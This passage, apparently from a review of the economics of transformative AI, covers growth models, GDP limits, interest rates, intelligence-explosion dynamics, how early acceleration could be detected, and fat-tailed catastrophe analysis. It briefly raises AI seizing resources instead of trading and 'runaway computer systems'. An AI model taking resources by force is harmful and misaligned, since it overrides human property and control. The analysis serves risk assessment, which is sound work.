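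|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI cuts costs on about 5% of tasks | Productivity up at most 0.66% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues | AI does up to almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | GDP up 1.6% to 32% by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Every task is essential; machines improve at past rates | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or 9.6% by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace workers at about $15,000 each | Growth above 30% if people save 20% |
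| Restrepo | Computers can do all valuable work | Output grows with computing power; labour's share falls to zero |

### Is AI labour or capital?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that an economics education can make people worse at reasoning about AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can found and run companies, do research and quickly learn to operate unfamiliar robots. Economists would call it capital because it isn't human. But it would be more like labour in that it would look for new work when its owner ran out of ideas, which an injection-moulding machine doesn't do.

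Byrnes also argues that a market for AGI could never settle at an equilibrium price. The value of labour doesn't keep falling as the number of workers grows, because people find new things to do. Manufactured goods get cheaper to make as production grows, because producers learn from experience. AGI would have both properties. Building more of it would make it cheaper to build without using up the profitable work available to it, so people would keep building more. Humanity grew from a few thousand people to billions in a similar way, but much more slowly.

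Economists can reply that supply and demand can balance at every moment while prices and quantities keep changing. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, the interest rate always equals the return on a new machine, so the market is in equilibrium even as the number of machines grows explosively. Byrnes describes the absence of a stable resting point, which growth theory can handle. Growth theory can also represent machines doing human work while keeping the categories "labour" and "capital", since an elasticity of substitution between them above 1 lets capital do what labour did.

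Jones and Tonetti think that dividing the economy into tasks also resolves an old difficulty for economists, which is whether a better computer counts as more productive capital or makes its user more productive. In a task model, it makes capital more productive at the tasks that computers do, and people benefit because those tasks complement their own. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes criticises, has also said that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity.

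These replies defend the equations, but Byrnes is mostly criticising how economists think. He says many of them assume that a result unlike any past automation must be a mistake. He also complains that economics trains people to think about trade that benefits both sides and to overlook the possibility that a more powerful party might take what it wants. None of the growth models described here includes theft or conquest, so an economist who uses one to predict how people would fare alongside AGI is assuming that property rights survive, and should state that assumption.

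Jakub Growiec, an economist who shares Byrnes's concern, would replace labour and capital with hardware and software. Hardware, such as muscles and motors, does physical work, and software, such as brains and programs, processes information. This has the advantage of putting AI and human thought in one category, where they can replace each other, while both still need hardware to act on the world. If the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software were 0.5 and the two had equal weights, unlimited AI would at most double the output of a fixed stock of equipment. Growth would then depend on how fast AI could build more equipment. The same kind of production function can still combine these new inputs.

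### What GDP leaves out

Even a correct growth forecast may be a poor guide to how much AI changes the world, because GDP counts mainly what people pay for. The economist Tom Cunningham argues that GDP will miss much of AI's effect. Suppose a family that would have paid a lawyer $500 to draft a will gets one from a free AI system and spends the $500 on a table. Total spending is unchanged, but the family has a table as well as a will. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes work by Coyle and Poquiz, who find that GDP overlooks free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

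GDP can also understate a change because it weights goods by how much people spend on them. Once a service becomes so cheap that it takes up little of people's budgets, even a thousandfold improvement adds little to measured growth. This has partly happened with computers. If AI made medical diagnosis nearly free while rents stayed high, GDP would largely reflect the rents.

GDP can also overstate how much people benefit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* points out that a monopolist can charge a high price for something that makes people worse off, and that AI could be very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Both would add to GDP.

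The economists defend GDP by arguing that it would reflect a transformation of most industries. If machines built houses, grew food and made medicines at a fraction of today's cost, people would buy far more of these goods, and statisticians would record the increase. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by official output figures, but require that statisticians include new products and update their samples often enough. This condition is sensible, though it makes their forecast partly a prediction about what statistical offices will do. GDP is the wrong measure for catastrophic risk, because an AI system could become dangerous without first raising anyone's income.

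### What interest rates might reveal

Instead of asking economists or AI researchers for forecasts, one could look at what investors do with their money. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to test whether financial markets expect transformative AI. The test relies on a standard equation:

r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate, or the interest rate after subtracting inflation, and g is the expected growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much.

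The equation gives the interest rate at which people are indifferent between spending a dollar now and saving it. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone became certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%. Another reason to expect high rates is that nobody would lend at 3% if they could buy machines that reproduced themselves at 30% a year.

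Expected extinction also raises the rate, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend. A 2% chance of extinction each year has about the same effect as adding two percentage points to ρ, and raises the rate in this example from 3% to 5%. Expecting either a good or a bad version of transformative AI therefore raises interest rates. If long-term rates are low, investors probably aren't confident that either will happen soon.

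But the test is much less sensitive when investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years and otherwise expect normal growth. A bond that pays $100 in twenty years is then worth 10% less to them, which raises its annual yield by −ln(0.9)/20, or about half a percentage point. A 10% chance of growth so fast that the $100 would hardly matter has almost the same effect. Even a 50% chance of either would add only about 3.5 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether they put the probability at 1% or 10%.

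Later market movements show how hard it is to isolate AI's effect. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% at the end of 2021 to more than 2% in October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates over the same period to bring down inflation, so most of the rise probably had nothing to do with AI, even though three points would be large enough to indicate a big change in beliefs about it.

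The equation also describes a typical person, and transformative AI might affect some people very differently from others. Workers who expect automation to lower their wages have a negative g and good reason to save more, which would lower interest rates. Trammell and Korinek note that automation might shift income towards people who save a larger share of it. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people tend to save more as a precaution when they fear a bad outcome they would survive.

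Investors may also be wrong, and trading may not correct the error. Anyone who knew that rates were too low could profit by borrowing heavily and waiting for them to rise, but lenders limit how much people can borrow, and someone who bets on an event twenty years away may run out of money first. A person who expects extinction has even less to gain, because the only way to benefit is to borrow and spend before it happens. The experts in the forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress on several tests, and investors had no obvious source of better information.

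### Disputes about numbers and disputes about structure

A disagreement is about numbers, rather than the structure of the model, if changing the numbers in one side's model would produce the other side's answer. This is partly true of Acemoglu's model. Larger inputs give a much larger gain, but no inputs will make his method represent new research or machines that build machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, replacing the business-wide rate of improvement with the computer industry's rate is enough to turn slow growth into explosive growth. The disagreements over the cost of an artificial worker, the saving rate and the values of ρ and θ are also about numbers.

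Other disagreements are about which equations belong in the model. They include whether innovation concentrates on bottlenecks, whether inputs should be labour and capital or hardware and software, and whether AI might seize resources instead of trading for them. All the options use the same algebra and calculus as existing growth theory, so choosing among them changes the model's assumptions and not its mathematics. The choice can still matter more than any parameter, because omitting a mechanism can rule out an outcome whatever the parameter values.

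The share of essential tasks that machines will never do is the hardest number to estimate. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task, but falls back to a low rate if 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so economists could not tell in time from economic data alone which path the economy was on.

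## How should a feedback loop in AI research be modelled?

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) retells the story because researchers now use the same kind of curve to model AI that helps to improve itself.

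On von Foerster's curve, population doubles each time half of the years remaining until 2026 go by. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, with 66 years left, so it should have had 6 billion by 1993 and 12 billion by 2010. It had about 5.6 billion and 7 billion in those years. The curve worked for a generation and then failed because people began having fewer children, which the formula could not represent.

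A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. The model must stop applying by then, and probably stops well before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. A model with a singularity can still be useful until it stops applying, as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until the food runs short. The practical question is how far and how fast the quantity rises before something outside the model stops it.

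The mathematician I. J. Good described the AI version in 1965. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, because researchers can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to reach a data centre.

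### The standard model

Economists start from an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the technology already reached. In the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, it is:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, which in models of AI usually means software efficiency, the amount of useful work a system gets from each unit of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. If β is above 0, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

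With a fixed number of researchers, the growth of A slows. If β is 1, for example, they add the same amount to A every year, so a growth rate that starts at 10% a year falls to 5% by the time A has doubled. A grows at a steady rate only if the workforce keeps growing. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as L, and this ratio is called r, the "returns to research effort". If research effort has grown by 20% a year for a long time and software efficiency by 28%, r is about 1.4.

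Now let AI do all the research. The labour available is C × A, where C is computing power, because doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Replacing L with CA, holding C fixed and measuring A relative to its starting level gives:

growth rate of A = g × A^(λ−β),

where g is the growth rate at the start.

| Returns to research effort | Exponent λ − β | Each doubling of A takes | Result |
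|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | negative | longer than the last | growth slows |
| r equal to 1 | zero | as long as the last | exponential growth |
| r above 1 | positive | less time than the last | infinite A at a finite date |

A^(−ε), where ε = λ − β, starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate of εg per unit of time. It reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at time 1/(εg), which is the date in the bottom row.

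Li and colleagues illustrate the formula with Chan and colleagues' central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give an ε of 0.39. They assume that efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, so g is about 0.154 a month. The singularity then arrives after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. They do not offer this as a forecast.

r determines whether there is a singularity but not when. With r unchanged, the wait is 23 months if λ is 1 instead of 1.40, and 47 months if λ is 0.5. The value of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, because in Ord's account of Jones's model λ is at most 1, since crowding can only make extra researchers less useful. A value above 1 might make sense if AI researchers became cleverer as well as more numerous, but that would need separate evidence. If β really were 1.01 and λ were 1, r would be just under 1 and growth would slow.

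### Are the returns high enough?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* used the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort and found that AI software has probably improved faster than that effort has grown, which implies an r above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

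That figure is easy to check. With an ε of 0.39, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6 and so on. The first nine doublings take 17.3 months in total, and by then efficiency is doubling about eleven times as fast as at the start.

The estimate of r is much less certain than the arithmetic. Li and colleagues point out that one of the estimates Chan and colleagues cite has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes both progress that fades and progress that explodes. The data used to estimate r also come from a period when people did most of the research, so using the estimate after full automation assumes that the same relationship still holds.

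Computing power may limit AI research more than ideas do. Researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments, and many automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments sometimes predict well how large systems will perform, and better research might improve those predictions, but some ideas may show their benefits only at full scale.

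Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research also offers some quick feedback, but biology offers much less, so an explosion in AI's ability to do AI research might not carry over to every other field.

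Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the model to several fields of research. They find that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

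Automating research in two fields can produce explosive growth even when automating either one alone would not. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1 in both software and hardware research. If AI automates only software research, r is 0.8 and growth fades. But the supply of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so if AI improves both, doubling each quadruples the labour. The exponent becomes 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is positive, so growth accelerates.

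In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not prevent the singularity if the automation of other tasks advanced fast enough. Similarly, weak links in the wider economy delay explosive growth but do not always stop it. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek worked on both this paper and Chan and colleagues', so the agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it would be if the papers were independent. Chan's other coauthors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

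### Must accelerating growth end in a singularity?

In the standard model, any growth that keeps speeding up past exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a side effect of the formula. He replaces A^(1+ε) with an unspecified function f(A), the speed at which A rises when it has reached a given level. Climbing a small step dA takes dA/f(A) of time, so the time to climb all the way to infinity is the sum of those steps:

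∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If the total is finite, there is a singularity. If it is infinite, there isn't.

If f(A) = A^(1+ε), A becomes infinite in finite time for any positive ε. The growth rate also rises for ever if f(A) = A log A, but the time to reach level A is then log(log A) minus a constant. That time has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, it reaches about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back, after about five months in this example.

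Ord thinks A log A could arise if each AI researcher's usefulness grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. He admits that this case falls in a narrow range, and a small amount of duplicated work would push growth outside it. This would be a minor objection if it were his only one.

The stronger part of the objection is that a differential equation assumes every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, people or AI systems have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

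Suppose the speed of improvement is A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. In the continuous model, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the improvements feed back once a year instead, A becomes A + A² at each round, which gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is very fast but still finite, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any period. However steep f is, it can't produce a singularity if the rounds have a fixed length.

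A singularity requires rounds that shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the nth 12/n, the rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit. A thousand rounds take about 90 months, and a million take about 173. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds take 24 months in total.

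By Ord's theorem, A has a singularity if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to an infinite amount. Ord names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner could complete infinitely many steps. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second takes one, and after four years the speed is infinite.

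### Why very fast growth without a singularity is the default

In the real world, a round probably has a minimum length. Ord's examples of loops range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, to months for a better way of training models from scratch, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. If there is a minimum, infinitely many rounds cannot fit into a finite time. Growth can still be faster than any exponential whenever f rises more than proportionally with A. Growth that is this fast but does not become infinite in finite time is normal in a model with rounds, whereas the continuous model needs a formula like A log A to produce it.

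A defender of the continuous model could answer that rounds overlap and that small improvements arrive every day. Chan and colleagues mention continuing to improve the same model after its initial training as a way around long training runs. Ord expects fast loops like these to run out of improvements unless the slower ones advance too, since an unchanged model can rewrite its surrounding software only so many times before there is little left to gain. The disagreement is therefore about how far the fast loops can go by themselves, which is an engineering question.

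Ord finds it plausible that each round would multiply A by a roughly constant factor. The explosion would then have three phases. Suppose each round doubles A, and automation cuts the length of a round from a year to a month. While the rounds are shortening, A grows faster than exponentially, going from doubling each year to increasing 4,096-fold each year. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, A grows exponentially at that higher rate. Later, growth flattens out as A approaches some limit of data, hardware or intelligence itself.

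As Ord says, none of this makes a feedback loop safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would have a year to deal with what would otherwise be a decade of progress.

One pair of his examples shows how little a singularity has to do with danger. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity, and it would take about a century to reach it. But if A starts at 1 in both, then after four rounds, or about two years, A has 620 digits in the first and is 3.1 in the second. For anyone worried about the next five years, what matters is how much A grows in the early rounds, not whether the model has a singularity under the theorem.

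Ord's correction also gives little support to the claim that reasoning about AI needs new mathematics. He changes an assumption about how AI research works. The difference equations this calls for, which proceed in rounds, are as old and ordinary as differential equations.

### Estimating the exponent from data

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use the same integral test and propose applying it to records that companies already keep. They would estimate the exponent that describes how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability. An exponent above 1 would signal possible runaway growth, and operators could respond by capping a data centre's power.

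That is worth monitoring, but Ord explains why it can't settle whether there is a singularity. The answer depends on f at every level of A, and data only cover the levels already reached. An exponent of 1.4 today could fall below 1 later, and an exponent of 0.9 could rise. Rising growth rates don't prove there is a singularity either. If growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% in successive months and continued in that way, A would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity.

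The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, which gives an exponent of 0. The rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which gives an exponent of 1. Jafari and colleagues fix a single scale so that everyone computes the same number, but another reasonable scale would give a different one.

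Ord finds that the choice of scale affects the exponent more than it affects whether a singularity occurs. If a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. A system that fails at 1% of tasks completes about 100 between failures, one that fails at 0.1% completes about 1,000, and one that never fails completes infinitely many. METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite once a model was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, even if the model was still bad at other things.

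### When the date is random

The formula 1/(εg) gives a single date, as if discoveries arrived on schedule. Li and colleagues model them as arriving at random. Each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor, and the expected wait for the next one shrinks as A rises, so that average progress follows the standard model. In their model, an explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date becomes a probability distribution whose width depends on how lumpy progress is.

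| Size of each improvement | Average date | Middle 90% of dates | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

All four rows use the same exponent and initial pace as the 16.65-month illustration. Luck averages out over hundreds of small improvements, but when there are only a handful of large ones, a single early or late discovery can shift the date by many months.

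In this model, the percentage uncertainty about the time left stays the same as the explosion approaches. If each improvement is a doubling, the average time left is 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, whatever has happened so far. An expected wait of four months means about 17 months remain on average, and an expected wait of four days means about 17 days remain.

Li and colleagues calculate that a response taking twelve months to prepare must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In their illustration, the doubling time is already 4.5 months when the loop starts, so a planner who waited until then would be too late to have a 95% chance.

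Their model also supports Ord's point about generation time. If an improvement helps research only after a fixed delay for training and deployment, there is no singularity, however short the delay. Growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold about half a year later. The result assumes that every improvement is subject to the delay, and a second channel with no delay could restore the singularity.

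Li and colleagues also ask what happens if people divert some of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety research. In the version without delays, diverting a constant half postpones the singularity from 16.65 months to about 44 but doesn't prevent it. The diverted share would have to rise with capability to turn the explosion into exponential growth, reaching 47% when A is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times that level. Even then, safety research might not keep up, because it has its own diminishing returns, which could be worse.

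### An infinite average wait

Randomness in the timing of discoveries matters less than uncertainty about the exponent. The wait for the singularity is 1/(εg), so it is very long when ε is positive but tiny. Li and colleagues prove that the average wait is infinite for a forecaster who is unsure about ε and doesn't rule out values just above zero. This holds even if the forecaster is certain that ε is positive and that the singularity will therefore come.

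The chance that the wait exceeds t is the chance that ε is below 1/(gt), which is close to a constant divided by t when t is large. In Li and colleagues' example, which uses a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, the constant is 8.67 months. If every wait longer than ten years is counted as ten years, raising that ceiling to twenty years increases the average wait by 8.67 × ln 2, or about six months. Each further doubling of the ceiling adds about another six months, so the average is infinite without a ceiling.

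An explosion can be likely within a few years even when the average wait is infinite. In the same example there is a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, and only 15% of waits are longer than five years. The average is infinite because of a small chance of waiting centuries, which hardly matters to anyone deciding what to do next year. The median and the chance of an explosion within a given period are both finite and much more useful. A similar tail in losses is harder to ignore, since it can make the expected loss infinite.

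### How soon could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues next ask how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential progress. They make the test easy by assuming that the observer sees every improvement and its date, knows the initial pace and exactly how fast the acceleration would be if it were happening, and makes one decision after a preset number of improvements.

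Each improvement of size h multiplies the pace of discovery by (1 + h)^ε. Write ℓ for the logarithm of that factor. For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.0372, so each one raises the pace by less than 4%. A single wait says almost nothing, because random waits vary about as much as their own average. But the gap between the two hypotheses widens with every improvement. After k of them the expected waits differ by about kℓ, so the evidence from that wait is worth roughly (kℓ)², and the total over n waits is about ℓ²n³/3. The chance of error falls to 5% when half the square root of this total reaches 1.645, the point that cuts off the top 5% of a bell curve. Solving for n gives:

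n ≈ (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3) = 3.19 × 0.0372^(−2/3) ≈ 29.

The exact number is 30 improvements, and the thirtieth arrives after 11.4 months on average. In nine cases out of ten, the explosion is then between 4.4 and 6.9 months away. Smaller improvements give earlier warning. At 1% each, the observer needs 130 but has them after 6.6 months, with about ten months left. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine, which take 17.3 months. By then research is already about eleven times as fast, and the explosion is probably one to three months away.

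A real observer would do worse, partly because they wouldn't know the initial pace. Li and colleagues expect this to raise the number of improvements needed by about 59%, though they haven't proved it. If each improvement is 10%, the observer would need about 46, which would leave roughly three months. Outsiders also see only papers, product releases and test scores, often months after the work, and somebody has to decide which of them count as improvements.

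### What the measurements show so far

Several companies publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people giving only broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. According to Li and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work by mid-August. OpenAI warned that growing computing power made the picture harder to interpret and that people still had to direct the work.

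Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's figures describe how the company works and don't estimate the effective research workforce or r. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 can't do some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days, and that success on benchmarks doesn't always speed up real projects.

Research speed also doesn't rise in proportion to the share of work that AI does. Suppose AI does 26% of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The project finishes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it would finish 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Most of the acceleration in this simple case comes from automating the last tenth of the work, so steady growth in AI's share could produce a late and sudden jump in speed, or no such jump if the last few tasks are never automated.

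Even a clear speed-up wouldn't show that r is above 1. If AI suddenly doubled the effective research workforce and λ were 1, progress would immediately double in speed whatever the value of β, and the speed-up could then fade. In the explosive version of the model, the pace keeps doubling at shrinking intervals. With the values in Li and colleagues' illustration, the first doubling takes 8.3 months, the second 4.2 and the third 2.1. A single doubling can't show whether the intervals are shrinking. Two or three more would be informative, but with those values there would be little time left to use the information.

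Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably approaching it. The quantities needed to tell how close they are remain poorly measured.

| Quantity | What it affects | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | Whether progress speeds up or fades after full automation | Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, with wide intervals |
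| λ and β separately | How soon an explosion would come | Rough estimates; the central λ is above the usual maximum of 1 |
| Computing power needed per useful experiment | Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop | Conflicting evidence |
| Tasks that resist automation | How much a large AI workforce could speed up research | No direct data |
| Shortest possible generation time | When growth would settle into a steady exponential | Training runs can take three months or more; the minimum is unknown |
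| Size of a typical improvement | How uncertain the date is, and how early anyone could detect acceleration | No empirical counterpart yet |

Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate r properly, researchers also need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Much of this information exists only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues find the companies' voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven.

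## Do expected values still guide choice when outcomes are extreme?

When the average wait is infinite, planners can use the median instead. But cost-benefit analysis needs the average loss, and a few rare disasters can make up most of it. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that for some catastrophes the average loss may have no useful limit. He was writing about the climate, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of comparable threats.

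### Fat tails

In a fat-tailed distribution, outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow more extreme. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares a bell curve with a Pareto distribution for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a level falls as a fixed power of that level. Both distributions give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

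| Warming of at least | Bell curve | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

From 6°C to 12°C, the probability falls by a factor of about eight under the Pareto distribution and by a factor of tens of millions under the bell curve. Data on ordinary outcomes do little to show which distribution is right, because the two agree in that range. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, concedes that nobody knows the true distributions but sees good reasons to think they have fat tails.

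The expected loss from a fat-tailed distribution can be finite or infinite. Suppose disasters come in sizes, each causing twice the loss of the one before. If each size is half as likely as the one before, every size adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total is infinite. If each is a third as likely, each adds two-thirds as much as the one before, and the total is finite. Both distributions have fat tails, but the expected loss is finite only in the second, where the probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow.

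### The dismal theorem

Weitzman sets consumption per person today to 1 and calls consumption per person about two centuries from now C, after subtracting any damage from climate change. Y is the natural logarithm of C, so it is 0 if consumption stays the same and about −0.69 if consumption halves.

In the standard utility function, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−θ), where θ is the same measure as in the interest-rate equation. With θ at 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. Apart from a discount for the delay, people today should give up an amount equal to the average of e^(−θY) to guarantee one more unit in the future. Weitzman uses this average as his index of the value of insuring the future.

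If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of e^(−θY) is e^(−θμ + θ²s²/2), which is finite. But people have to infer s from a limited number of observations, so there is always some chance that the true spread is much wider than it appears. Weitzman starts from a prior in which the probability of a large s falls only as a power of s. Averaging the bell curve over every value of s that is still possible given the data produces Student's t distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has tails that also fall only as a power of the distance from the center.

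The average of e^(−2Y) is infinite if the probability density of Y falls only as a power of |Y| when Y is very negative. Suppose the density falls in proportion to 1/|Y|¹⁰. Between Y = −10 and Y = −20, it shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, while e^(−2Y) grows by a factor of about 485 million. More data would raise the power from 10 to 100 or 1,000, but the average would still be infinite because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Discounting doesn't help either, since a fixed fraction of infinity is still infinite.

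At Y = −20, though, consumption is two billionths of today's level, and everyone would have died long before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore puts a floor, D (for "death"), under consumption. The floor depends on λ, which is like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. If λ is 100, people would give up about 1% of their consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. When θ is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 100 puts it at about 1% of today's consumption.

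With any fixed floor, the value of insuring the future is finite. Weitzman's dismal theorem is that this value rises without limit as λ does, however much data there is. The answer therefore depends on the choice of λ for any finite body of evidence, and nobody knows how to measure λ. The theorem does not prove that the expected loss from climate change is infinite.

The choice of λ matters even without a fat tail. Weitzman's utility function (with θ at 2) implies that people should give up as much as pλ/(1 + pλ) of their consumption to remove a catastrophic risk of probability p. In his example, p is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so the share is 83%. With the same p, the share would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if it were 10,000.

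### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus responded the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), concluding that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He explained these more simply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), using the example of rules for building near an earthquake fault. If planners work out a safe distance from the fault for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000, the distance usually soon stops changing much. Where the dismal theorem holds, the distance would keep growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, and there would be no best rule.

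One condition is that an extra unit of consumption must become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks this is unrealistic. A society that valued consumption this way would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero, even if the probability of that were 10 to the power of minus one million.

The other condition concerns how quickly very low consumption becomes unlikely. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its old level is proportional to c^a. Halving c divides that chance by 2^a and multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption by 2^θ, so the average value is finite only if θ is below a. Nordhaus estimated a from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as typical, he concluded that the result would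 be infinite only if θ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

That threshold should be 3. Nordhaus used a formula meant for the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he had estimated. For the worst disasters the threshold would be 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which is uncomfortably close to the usual θ of 2. The countries in his data could also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would be impossible after a global collapse. His evidence still counts against the dismal theorem, but less strongly than he thought.

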